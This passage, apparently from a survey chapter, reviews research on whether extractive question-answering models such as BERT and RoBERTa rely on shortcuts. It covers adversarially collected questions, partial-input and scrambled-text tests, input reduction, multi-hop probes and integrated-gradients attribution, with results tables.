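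The table gives F1 on the test questions. "All four" means SQuAD plus the three adversarial training sets, and the human scores come from one randomly chosen validator per question.

| Who answers | Trained on | SQuAD | Questions BiDAF got wrong | Questions BERT got wrong | Questions RoBERTa got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
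| BERT | SQuAD | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| BiDAF | All four | 70.4 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 27.4 |
| BERT | All four | 87.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa | All four | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

The questions became somewhat harder for people as the model in the loop became stronger, but far harder for BERT and RoBERTa. The human scores may be slightly too high, since validation had already removed questions that none of the three validators could answer. Even so, people scored 47 points higher than RoBERTa on the questions collected against it. A set collected against an old model also becomes outdated, as RoBERTa trained on all four sets came within 4.4 points of people on the BiDAF questions.

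### Newer scores and a confusion of names

AdversarialQA is easy to confuse with the test sets that Jia and Liang made by adding distractor sentences, which papers often call Adversarial SQuAD. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) cites Jia and Liang's 2017 paper as the source of AdversarialQA. Its results almost certainly come from Bartolo and colleagues' questions, because every score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 3,000, the combined size of their three validation sets.

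Štefánik and colleagues used AdversarialQA as one of several measures to rank models trained only on SQuAD. The best on AdversarialQA, a large DeBERTa, reached 41.9% exact match, compared with 89.3% on SQuAD, and BERT-base reached 20.7%. T5-Large, which writes out its answer instead of marking a span, scored 37.9%, the same as a large ELECTRA. People average about 60% on these validation questions, so models trained this way were still well behind people in 2025. T5-Large is small by current standards, though, and its score is a poor guide to how today's chat models would do.

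### Hard questions and wrong reasons

The model used to collect each set scores 0% exact match on it because the set includes only questions that model got wrong. A careful reader who gets one question in ten wrong would also score zero on a test made up only of those questions, so the model's score cannot show that it used a shortcut.

Some of the failures are specific to a single training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with different random starting values and a different order of examples. On the test questions collected against the same model design, exact match rose from zero to 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. They suggest collecting questions against several models at once, so that the questions depend less on the chance failures of one model.

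A randomised experiment helps separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fool it. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups used the same pool of passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. For each passage, the researchers then compared equal numbers of ordinary questions, randomly chosen questions written to fool BERT, and questions that had fooled it.

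The BERT model that the workers were trying to fool scored 49.1 F1 on the ordinary questions, 45.2 on the random sample of questions written to fool it, and 17.1 on those that had fooled it. Trying to fool BERT lowered its score by only about 4 points, and keeping only the successful attempts lowered it by another 28. BERT scored 80.5 on validation questions of the kind it had trained on, so moving to questions by new writers lowered its score by about 31 points, far more than trying to fool it did.

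The selected questions were also hard for RoBERTa, which none of the workers was trying to fool. It scored 50.1, 44.5 and 16.7 on the same three sets. The two models may share a shortcut, but the questions may also be legitimately difficult or have wrong reference answers. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong also selects for wrong reference answers, and validators checked only about a fifth of the questions in this study.

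Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, asked whether such tests put the model that the questions were written to defeat at a disadvantage. They found signs of this in AdversarialQA, but only two of the models they tested, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, had also been used to collect questions, which is too few for a firm conclusion. The scores in the table above also suggest a disadvantage. RoBERTa beats BERT on the questions collected against BERT, and BERT narrowly beats RoBERTa on those collected against RoBERTa, even after both have trained on everything.

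Phang and colleagues have firmer evidence from a related method, in which a program removes the examples that a given model finds easy from an existing dataset. They tested 18 models on four datasets of language inference and commonsense questions. Apart from the weakest models, which already ranked near the bottom, almost every model dropped several places when the examples had been filtered using a model of the same design. On the two inference datasets, which had individual annotators' labels, filtering with stronger models also left more examples on which people disagreed. The adversarial tests were harder for all the models, and Phang and colleagues don't reject such tests. They recommend evaluating many models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. Filtering is cruder than having people write questions, so human-written questions may not have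 these problems to the same degree.

The content of the questions hints at shortcuts better than the scores do. Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from each set. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question in 57% of the SQuAD sample but only 8% of the BiDAF sample. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Dates, names and numbers also became rarer as answers. Similarly, in Kaushik and colleagues' sets of 1,130 validation questions, the number of "when" questions fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 in the random sample of questions written to fool BERT and 50 in the set that had fooled it.

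People who try to defeat a model learn to avoid questions where word overlap and answer type would help it. This is consistent with models depending on those cues, but a model that reads properly would also find plainly worded questions easier, as people do. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test that removes the cues without making the questions harder in other ways. Annotators who write questions freely do both at once.

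### Does training on these questions help?

If the questions expose reliance on shortcuts, training on them might reduce it. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sets of 10,000 questions and tested it on questions collected against RoBERTa. It scored 22.1 F1 after training on SQuAD, 39.9 after training on questions collected against BiDAF, 38.8 after those collected against BERT, and 41.0 after those collected against RoBERTa. Questions collected against BiDAF, a much weaker model, were almost as useful as those collected against RoBERTa itself. The failures must therefore have something in common that a strong model can learn. BiDAF could not learn it, scoring 11.6 on new questions of the same kind after training on questions collected against it, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD.

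Training on the adversarial questions lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions. Its SQuAD score was 82.8 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but 80.0 after the BiDAF set, 75.1 after the BERT set and 72.1 after the RoBERTa set. Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, instead of training on them alone, removed the loss.

Kaushik and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern when they compared adversarial questions with ordinary ones that other workers had written about the same passages. On Bartolo and colleagues' RoBERTa questions, RoBERTa scored 21.9% exact match after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions. On SQuAD, for example, it scored 56.4% after ordinary questions, 51.9% after a random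 sample of those written to fool it, and 42.6% after those that had succeeded. One exception was DROP, which requires counting and comparing, and on which adversarial training often helped. DROP's creators had also used a model in the loop when collecting questions.

Training on questions written to defeat a model helped mostly on tests built like the training data, as when Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on AddSent. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that the incentive to fool a model skews the mix of questions, because workers settle on whatever kind fools it quickly. They suggest giving workers an existing question to edit instead of having them write one from scratch.

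Their results may not hold for every form of adversarial collection. Mixing the adversarial questions with the original training data narrowed the differences in results on other datasets. The experiment also kept the opposing models fixed. Phang and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues (2021), who obtained better models by collecting adversarial data over many successive rounds than over fewer rounds.

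Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different datasets and measured how much accuracy it lost on SQuAD questions where a known shortcut does not work. The average relative loss was 3.17% after training on SQuAD and only very slightly lower, 2.79%, after training on AdversarialQA, which was built specifically from questions that models got wrong.

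## Removing or scrambling parts of the question and passage

If researchers cut the question about the Scholastic journal down to the word "when" and a model still answers "September 1876", the model can find that answer without the rest of the question. Tests of this kind delete or shuffle information that a reader would need and count how many answers remain correct. Researchers don't have to write misleading sentences or new questions for these tests, so they are easy to run on whole datasets.

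Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, describe how to test whether a question requires a given skill by removing the information that skill relies on, such as word order. If even one model answers correctly both before and after the removal, the question is solvable without that skill. A model's failure after the removal is much weaker evidence that the skill is needed, because another model might have answered correctly from the same altered input.

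Researchers can remove or scramble text in the test examples alone or in the training data as well. Retraining a model on the altered examples shows how well it can answer when the remaining cues are all it has to learn from. Testing a model trained on unaltered data reveals more about that model, but the model may fail only because it has never seen such input.

### The question alone, or the passage alone

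Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained existing networks separately on passage-only and question-only data. For the passage-only data, they assigned questions at random and left each passage with its original answer. For the question-only data, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them.

On some datasets, models often answered correctly without the real question or the passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short machine-generated stories, a network without the real question got more than half the answers right. On another bAbI task, a network given only the question reached 91% accuracy, compared with 93% for the full input. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. One network was slightly better at filling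 in verbs without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%).

SQuAD was much harder to answer from the question or passage alone. QANet, a leading system just before BERT, scored 79.1 F1 normally, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. The question-only score means little, since a model can hardly locate an answer in a passage replaced with gibberish. The passage-only score is more informative. SQuAD usually has several questions about the same paragraph, so a model that ignores the question can't answer them all correctly.

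A SQuAD model has to use something in the question, but a few words may be enough to answer many questions. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* tested BiDAF on just the first words of each question. Its F1 fell from 77.2 with the full question to 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. The average question has about 12 words, so the model kept more than half of its score with about a third of the question.

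The same paper classed SQuAD questions as hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only their first two words and the answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question. BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on these questions, which made up 15.7% of the total. Some of that drop is expected, because the first condition excludes questions that BiDAF had already shown it could answer. But the annotators also labelled 30 hard questions and 30 easy ones without knowing which were which. Matching words was enough for 59.1% of the valid easy questions and 21.7% of the valid hard ones, while the share that needed outside knowledge rose from 22.7% to 47.8%.

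Deleting text can also help a model. On Jia and Liang's AddSent passages, when the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer, BiDAF scored 58.2 F1 with the full passage and 81.1 with only that sentence. Evidently, it could extract the answer from the right sentence, but the competing text lowered its score.

### Function words, word order and sentence order

Sugawara and colleagues damaged the text of ten datasets in twelve ways and tested BERT-large on the results. The table gives F1 on SQuAD 1.1 for some of these kinds of damage. The first column of scores is for a model trained on normal text, and the second is for one trained on text with the same damage.

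| What the model saw | Normal training | Damaged training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 91.5 | – |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | – |
| Passage without function words | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 68.5 | – |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 82.4 |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | 68.0 |
| Every word replaced by a code | – | 61.2 |
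| Passage without content words | 17.4 | – |
| Only "who", "when" and similar words of the question | 15.2 | – |
| No question | 12.0 | – |

Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "under". Removing them from the passage on precipitation deletes "under", the word that shows gravity is a cause, but BERT's average score over all questions fell by only 11 points.

Sugawara and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and a number, such as "noun27", using the same code wherever the word recurred in the question or passage. This hid the words' meanings and left only their parts of speech and which words the question shared with the passage, yet the model still scored 61.2 on SQuAD. That is strong evidence that matching patterns of words can solve much of SQuAD. On HotpotQA, which has ten paragraphs per question, the codes lowered the score from 63.6 to 16.8. When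 the researchers left out the irrelevant paragraphs, the model scored 56.4 with codes and 76.3 without, so much of the difficulty came from having more text to search.

After retraining, BERT's score on passages with words shuffled inside each sentence rose from 62.1 to 82.4, so most of the first drop came from its unfamiliarity with scrambled text and not from missing information. To keep the answer intact, the program cut the text into pieces of the same length as the answer and shuffled those, which preserves a fair amount of word order when the answer is long.

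Removing pronouns, causal words such as "because", or logical words such as "not" lowered BERT's score by at most half a point each. But if only a few questions depend on a "not", an average over the whole dataset gives almost no evidence about how BERT handles them.

People can also answer some questions from damaged text. Someone who sees "Tesla", "moved" and "Chicago" in one jumbled sentence can make a good guess at what it said. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered correctly and judged whether the damaged passage still gave a person a reasonable basis for the answer. It did for all 20 without function words, for 14 with words shuffled inside sentences and for 8 with words shuffled across the passage. BERT's scores on the sampled questions were 86.7%, 70.5% and 53.3%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that BERT still gets many of these questions right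 because the damaged passage still contains the evidence.

The gap was much wider on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams. With words shuffled across the passage, people could have answered 30% of the sampled questions, while BERT answered 75%. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that the answer options contain cues that people don't notice.

### Five datasets with damaged questions

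In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a separate BERT-base model on each of five datasets and tested each model on altered versions of its own dataset. The datasets include Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia questions), QuAC (questions from a dialogue about a Wikipedia article) and NewsQA (questions about CNN stories). The scores are F1.

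| Change to the test data | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 33.3 | 60.1 |
| Passage sentences shuffled | 70.5 | 38.7 | 64.5 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| First half of the question | 36.4 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 25.2 | 43.6 |
| First word of the question | 22.8 | 31.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| No question | 49.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.4 |
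| Filler word added to the question | 69.5 | 56.5 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 54.8 |

The score of 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0 with no question comes mainly from unanswerable questions, on which abstaining is correct. When Sugawara and colleagues ran the same test with BERT-large, it abstained on every question and scored 50.1. Sen and Saffari's versions of all five datasets include unanswerable questions, so abstaining may have raised the other scores in that row too.

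The Natural Questions result is more worrying, because BERT kept about two-thirds of its score when it was given only the first word of the question. Part of this is because the first word often indicates the type of answer needed. Sen and Saffari wrote a rule that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on, and it scored 35.9. BERT scored well above that, at 50.3, so it was also using other cues in the passage.

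They also counted how many of their five models answered each question correctly. When an answerable question shared more words with the passage, more models got it right. For unanswerable questions, fewer models were right when the overlap was greater, as they more often gave an answer where none existed.

In another experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same passage. The SQuAD model still scored 32.1 F1 on answerable test questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training. They take this as a sign that some questions are trivial, but the evidence is weak. SQuAD 2.0 has about 87,000 answerable training questions, so nearly 9,000 kept their correct answers, and the random errors had no consistent pattern for the model to learn. Bartolo and colleagues' RoBERTa did well on SQuAD after training on a similar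 number of questions.

The models failed most clearly when the questions were reworded. Adding "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb lowered the SQuAD model's score by 6.1 points, even though the question still meant the same thing. Most models' answers hardly changed when the question was negated. The Natural Questions model scored 68.9 on negated questions when graded against the original answers, where a high score is bad, compared with 73.5 on the normal questions.

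The SQuAD model seemed to handle negation very well, repeating its original answer less than 3% of the time when a question was negated. But in its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. The model had most likely learned to abstain whenever a question contained a negation, which would also explain why Tran and colleagues' attack works.

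### Reducing a question to nonsense

The tests so far apply the same damage to every question. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead searched for the words that each individual question could lose. Their method, input reduction, leaves the passage alone and shortens the question:

1. For each question word xᵢ, estimate how much the model's confidence in its answer y would fall without it: importance(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ).
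2. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
3. If the model still chooses exactly the same span, go back to the first step with the shorter question. Stop when any further deletion would change the answer.

Occlusion, an attribution method, uses the same formula, though Feng and colleagues approximated it with gradients to save time. Their program also tried removing several of the least important words at each step to find the shortest possible question. Their SQuAD model was DrQA, which predates BERT.

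One passage says that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system and that Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

In a second example, the passage says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos", the only word that tells a reader which team the question is about. The model's confidence in the start and end of "Stanford University" changed little, from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88. It was still 0.93 and 0.90 after further removals had reduced the question to "Where did practice Super?"

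The reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. Crowdworkers scored 80.58 F1 on a sample of the original questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones. When asked to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

DrQA probably used more of the question than "did", although the evidence comes from fixed deletions tested on other models. BERT-large scored only 15.2 F1 on SQuAD when it saw just the question's "who" or "when", and QANet scored 14.8 without the real question. If questions hardly mattered, these scores would be far higher. Input reduction tries many deletions and keeps only those that preserve the answer, so it finds the words that happen to work for one question.

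Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. In a well-calibrated model, confidence matches accuracy, so about 90% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. DrQA was trained only on complete questions with an answer in the passage. It saw no examples that would teach it to be less confident about "did", and it had to choose a span regardless.

They tested this explanation by training the model further, rewarding it for answering normal questions correctly and for spreading its probability over many possible answers (high entropy) on reduced ones. Its score on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03, and the average reduced question grew to 4.97 words. The Tesla question was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", which the model answered with a confidence of 0.52. People scored 51.61 F1 on the new reduced questions. Much of the nonsense in the earlier reduced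 questions therefore came from how the model handled nonsensical input, and is little evidence of how it answered ordinary questions.

The Broncos example is harder to dismiss because the question is still almost a normal sentence after one deletion, and the passage mentions two teams and two places. A model that relied on the team's name should have become much less confident.

### Two-passage questions answered from one passage

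HotpotQA's questions are meant to require facts from two paragraphs, so a natural deletion test is to withhold one of them. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT model that reads each of a question's ten paragraphs separately, so it cannot combine facts from them. It proposes an answer from each paragraph and returns the one from the paragraph it scores as most likely to contain an answer. It reached 67.08 F1 on the validation set, while the best system on the leaderboard at the time reached 69.76 on the test set.

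One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. As with the question about Sachin Warrier's employer, a model can skip the first step, because the paragraph on bonobos is the only one of the ten about an animal.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 of these linked questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had just one plausible candidate among the ten paragraphs, as in the bonobo case, and 26 contained more detail than needed to find the answer. Eight were ordinary one-step questions, and the remaining four had faulty answers.

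They then tried to repair the dataset by choosing irrelevant paragraphs that the model rated as likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell to 46.84, but retraining it on paragraphs chosen the same way raised the score to 60.10. The retrained model still could not connect two paragraphs, so the new paragraphs must have left plenty of other cues.

This shows what a model could do with HotpotQA, but not what models that read all ten paragraphs together actually do. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure that in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. One of their questions asks, in effect, which country became independent when the Cold War started. To answer it properly, a model has to learn from one paragraph that the Cold War started in 1947, then use that year to find India in another. A model could also just look for a country gaining independence. Trivedi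 and colleagues call it disconnected reasoning when a model handles the two facts without using either to find the other.

One probe measures disconnected reasoning, which means answering a question without connecting its two supporting paragraphs. It runs the model twice, removing a different supporting paragraph each time, and keeps the more confident answer. The model never sees both paragraphs together, so it cannot have connected them. For each question, the lower of the model's normal score and its probe score counts as disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a pre-trained model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting its disconnected reasoning score. A much simpler network had about as many points left, so most of XLNet's advantage came from questions that didn't require connecting the paragraphs.

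To check whether unfamiliar input was affecting the results, Trivedi and colleagues repeated the probe after training the model on 1% or 5% of the altered examples. The results changed very little. They also tested an XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its normal and probe scores were nearly identical, as they should be for a model that cannot connect paragraphs.

But a model may connect two facts when it has both and still guess well when it has only one. Human readers in Min and colleagues' study scored 87.37 F1 on 200 linked questions with all ten paragraphs, and a separate group still scored 82.06 without the linking paragraph. A subtraction like the probe's would credit people with only about five points for connecting facts, but this doesn't show that people who see both paragraphs ignore one of them. Likewise, the 17.5 points are better read as the part of XLNet's score for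 which there is evidence that it connected facts, while the source of the rest of the score is undecided.

### Able to ignore the text, or ignoring it

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this gap directly in a related task, natural language inference, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In this task, a model is given a premise and must classify whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. A RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis chose the right label 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one given both sentences. Many researchers had taken such hypothesis-only results as a sign that full models ignore the premise too.

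Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a model could get right from the hypothesis alone, or from simple word patterns, and rewrote 300 premises so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed her in a lush green field, and in the new one the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old label and be wrong. The full RoBERTa, without any retraining, chose the new label for 76% to 90% of the examples in five of the six kinds of change. In the sixth, where a hypothesis that had been merely possible now followed from the premise, it chose the new label for only 42%.

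The finding does not hold for every model and task. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the same idea to more datasets and found that some models trained on full inputs do rely on one part of them, depending on the task and the data.

In reading comprehension, the equivalent is to replace a word instead of deleting it. Replacing the team's name in the question with "Panthers" changes the correct answer from Stanford University to the San Jose State facility. A model that answers "Stanford University" to both questions has ignored the team's name, and unusual wording can't explain the error because the new question is still ordinary English.

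## Tracing an answer back to words with attribution

Attribution scores each input word by how much it contributed to an answer the model has already given. Suppose a model answers "September 1876" to the question about the Scholastic journal. If "when" accounts for nearly all of the total score, the model probably took the shortcut, while high scores for "Scholastic" and "began" would suggest that it used the words that justify the answer.

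Distractor sentences and deletions test for weaknesses that researchers already suspect, but attribution can reveal cues that nobody had in mind. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied attribution to a network that classifies questions by the kind of answer they need. Most of the high-scoring phrases made sense, such as "how many" for questions about numbers, but the name "charles" also had a high score for yes/no questions.

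### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. As a score for importance, it can miss an input that decided the answer, because the gradient there can be zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, when a model already gives an answer a probability of nearly 1, a small change to any one word hardly changes that probability.

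Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at an uninformative input, called the baseline, and runs in a straight line to the real input. For a model output F, a baseline x′ and an input x, the score of the *i*-th input is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α is the position on the path, 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. In reading comprehension, F is typically the probability of the model's answer, and the inputs are the numbers in the words' vectors. Adding the scores of all the numbers in a word's vector gives a score for the word. In practice a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought it within 5%.

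The scores obey a simple rule, known as completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 for the real input and 0.1 for the baseline, the words' scores add up to the difference, 0.8. A score of 0.2 for "when" then attributes a quarter of the increase to that word, and a negative score means that a word lowered the answer's probability. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) both treat the rule that scores add up to this difference as the reason they can be interpreted. The rule also helps check the calculation, because the program needs more points if the scores don't add up to the difference.

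Every score is relative to the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for images and replace each word's vector with zeros for text. A vector of zeros doesn't correspond to any real word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros is the extreme case of an unimportant word.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies its method, integrated gradients, mainly by its mathematical properties. If a score looks strange, it is hard to tell from experiments whether the cause is the model or the attribution method. The paper therefore sets conditions that any sensible method should meet. For example, an input that never affects the output should score zero, and two networks whose outputs match on every input should get the same scores. These conditions rule out some bad methods, but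 researchers still need to test whether the scores reflect what a particular model computed.

### A toy case with two words

Occlusion, which is easier to understand, masks one word at a time and measures how much the prediction changes, as in the importance formula that Feng and colleagues used to shorten questions. A toy case shows how differently the two methods can score the same model.

Suppose two models each take two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each input is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent, and an output of 1 means the model gives the correct answer. The first model is correct only when both words are present, so its output is x₁·x₂. The second is correct when at least one word is present, so its output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂.

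The baseline is (0,0) and the real input is (1,1), so x₁ and x₂ both equal α along the path. For the model that needs both words, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5. For the model that needs only one of the words, the gradient is 1 − x₂, which is 1 − α, and the integral is also 0.5. The calculation for x₂ is the same.

Occlusion scores a word by how much the output drops when that word is masked. If the model needs both words, masking x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₁ scores 1. If either word is enough, masking x₁ leaves the output at 1, so x₁ scores 0.

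| | Both words needed | Either word suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one word | 0 | 1 |
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients score of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion score of each word | 1 | 0 |

If x₁ is part of the right evidence and x₂ is a shortcut, the model that needs both will fail when the evidence is missing, while the model that can use either will keep giving the same answer from the shortcut alone. Integrated gradients gives the evidence a score of 0.5 in both cases, so a substantial score for the right words does not show that the model depends on them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

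Occlusion does distinguish the two models, but its scores are easy to misread. Where both words score 0, removing both would still lower the output from 1 to 0, so the zeros don't mean that neither word matters. The scores also add up to 2 in one case and 0 in the other, while the output rises by exactly 1 in both. Passages often contain several cues to the same answer, so a word can have a low occlusion score simply because another word is enough to produce that answer.

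Masking the two words separately and together would answer the question in the toy case, since there are only four combinations of masked and unmasked words. Twenty words have more than a million combinations, so researchers have to choose which ones to try.

Integrated gradients can give an input a score of zero even when changing that input would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a model whose output is the smaller of its two inputs. If the baseline is (0,0) and the real input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, x₁ is the smaller input all along the path between them, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Another method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives each of them 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

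### Predicting which distractors will work

A question word with a high attribution score should affect how the model responds to an attack. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested this on the pre-BERT system QANet, using distractor sentences from Jia and Liang's AddSent.

Their baseline was an empty question with the original passage left in place, so the scores divide up the change in the answer's probability when the question is added. Passage words are the same at both ends of the path, so they score zero however the model uses them. For the SQuAD question about precipitation, this method could score the question words "causes" and "fall", but it could not reveal whether the model used the passage word "under".

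This baseline also works poorly when the model can answer without the question. If the model would pick the only date in a passage without seeing a question, the answer's probability is already high at the baseline, which leaves little increase to divide among the question words. Mudrakarta and colleagues had this problem with a model that answers questions about images, which kept 44.3% of its accuracy when every question was empty. They left out cases in which emptying the question didn't change the answer, because the scores are uninformative when that happens.

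They first examined 100 AddSent examples for QANet by hand. Some distractors worked because they altered a word to which the model gave little weight. One question asks whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, and "Super" had a low attribution score. A distractor about someone replacing Jeff Dean after "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model. Other distractors worked because they included a question word that was missing from the passage, such as "hotel" in a question about where the Panthers stayed.

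Distractor sentences tended not to change the model's answer when they left out a question word with a high attribution score. For example, "Australia" scored highly in a question about Victoria's rank in Australia by gross state product, and a distractor about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not change the answer.

Mudrakarta and colleagues checked this pattern on 1,000 attacks against questions that QANet had originally answered correctly, of which 508 succeeded. Attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a highly scored noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

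The scores predict success, but only weakly. The percentages imply that about 400 sentences lacked an important word and about 600 did not. Predicting success every time would have been right in 51% of cases. Predicting failure instead whenever an important word was missing would have raised that to about 61%.

Part of this improvement may come simply from reduced word overlap. A distractor without "Australia" shares one fewer word with the question, and Jia and Liang's results already suggested that closer matches make stronger distractors. A fairer test would also include distractors that leave out a low-scoring noun, but Mudrakarta and colleagues report no such comparison.

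The researchers edited some failed distractors to restore the question's important words. For a question asking who was Count of Melfi, a sentence about Jeff Dean being the mayor of Bracco had no effect, but changing "Bracco" to "Melfi" made the attack work. This is good evidence that QANet relied on "Melfi" and gave too little weight to "Count". However, in three of the five published examples, the researchers also moved the sentence to the front of the passage, so the restored word may not be the only reason for the change.

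These examples show overstability in individual questions. QANet used "Australia" and "Melfi", as a careful reader would, but neglected other words that such a reader would need.

Mudrakarta and colleagues' work on other tasks shows how attribution can suggest a test. A model that answers questions about tables was asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, and it chose the operation "first", which picks the first row. Attribution showed that the word "gold" had triggered this choice, and the answer was right only because the table happened to be sorted. The researchers then tested the model on tables altered to expose reliance on row order, and its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

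On the image task, they put phrases with no content in front of the questions. "In not many words", built from words that often had high scores, lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. "Answer this", built from words with low scores, lowered it only to 55.7%. High scores had therefore marked words that influenced the model even though they should not have mattered.

### Passage words in the layers of BERT

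To study the passage instead, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, applied integrated gradients inside BERT-base. This model has 12 layers, and each layer receives a vector for every word and passes a revised vector to the next. For each layer, their procedure was as follows:

1. Treat the vectors entering the layer as the input, and the rest of the network above them as the function F.
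2. Calculate integrated gradients for each passage word, starting from a vector of zeros and using 50 points on the path.
3. Take the length of each word's vector of scores as its importance, and scale these lengths so that they add up to 1 over the passage.
4. Select the five most important words and count how many belong to the answer, how many also occur in the question, and how many are within five words of the answer.

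They limited the count to five words because the layers differed mainly in their highest-ranked words. When they removed the top two words from every layer's ranking, the remaining importance was spread almost evenly.

The table gives the share of the top five words in each category, in percent. DuoRC is another span-extraction dataset, with longer passages.

| Passage words | SQuAD, first layer | SQuAD, last layer | DuoRC, first layer | DuoRC, last layer |
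|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer | 27.0 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 |
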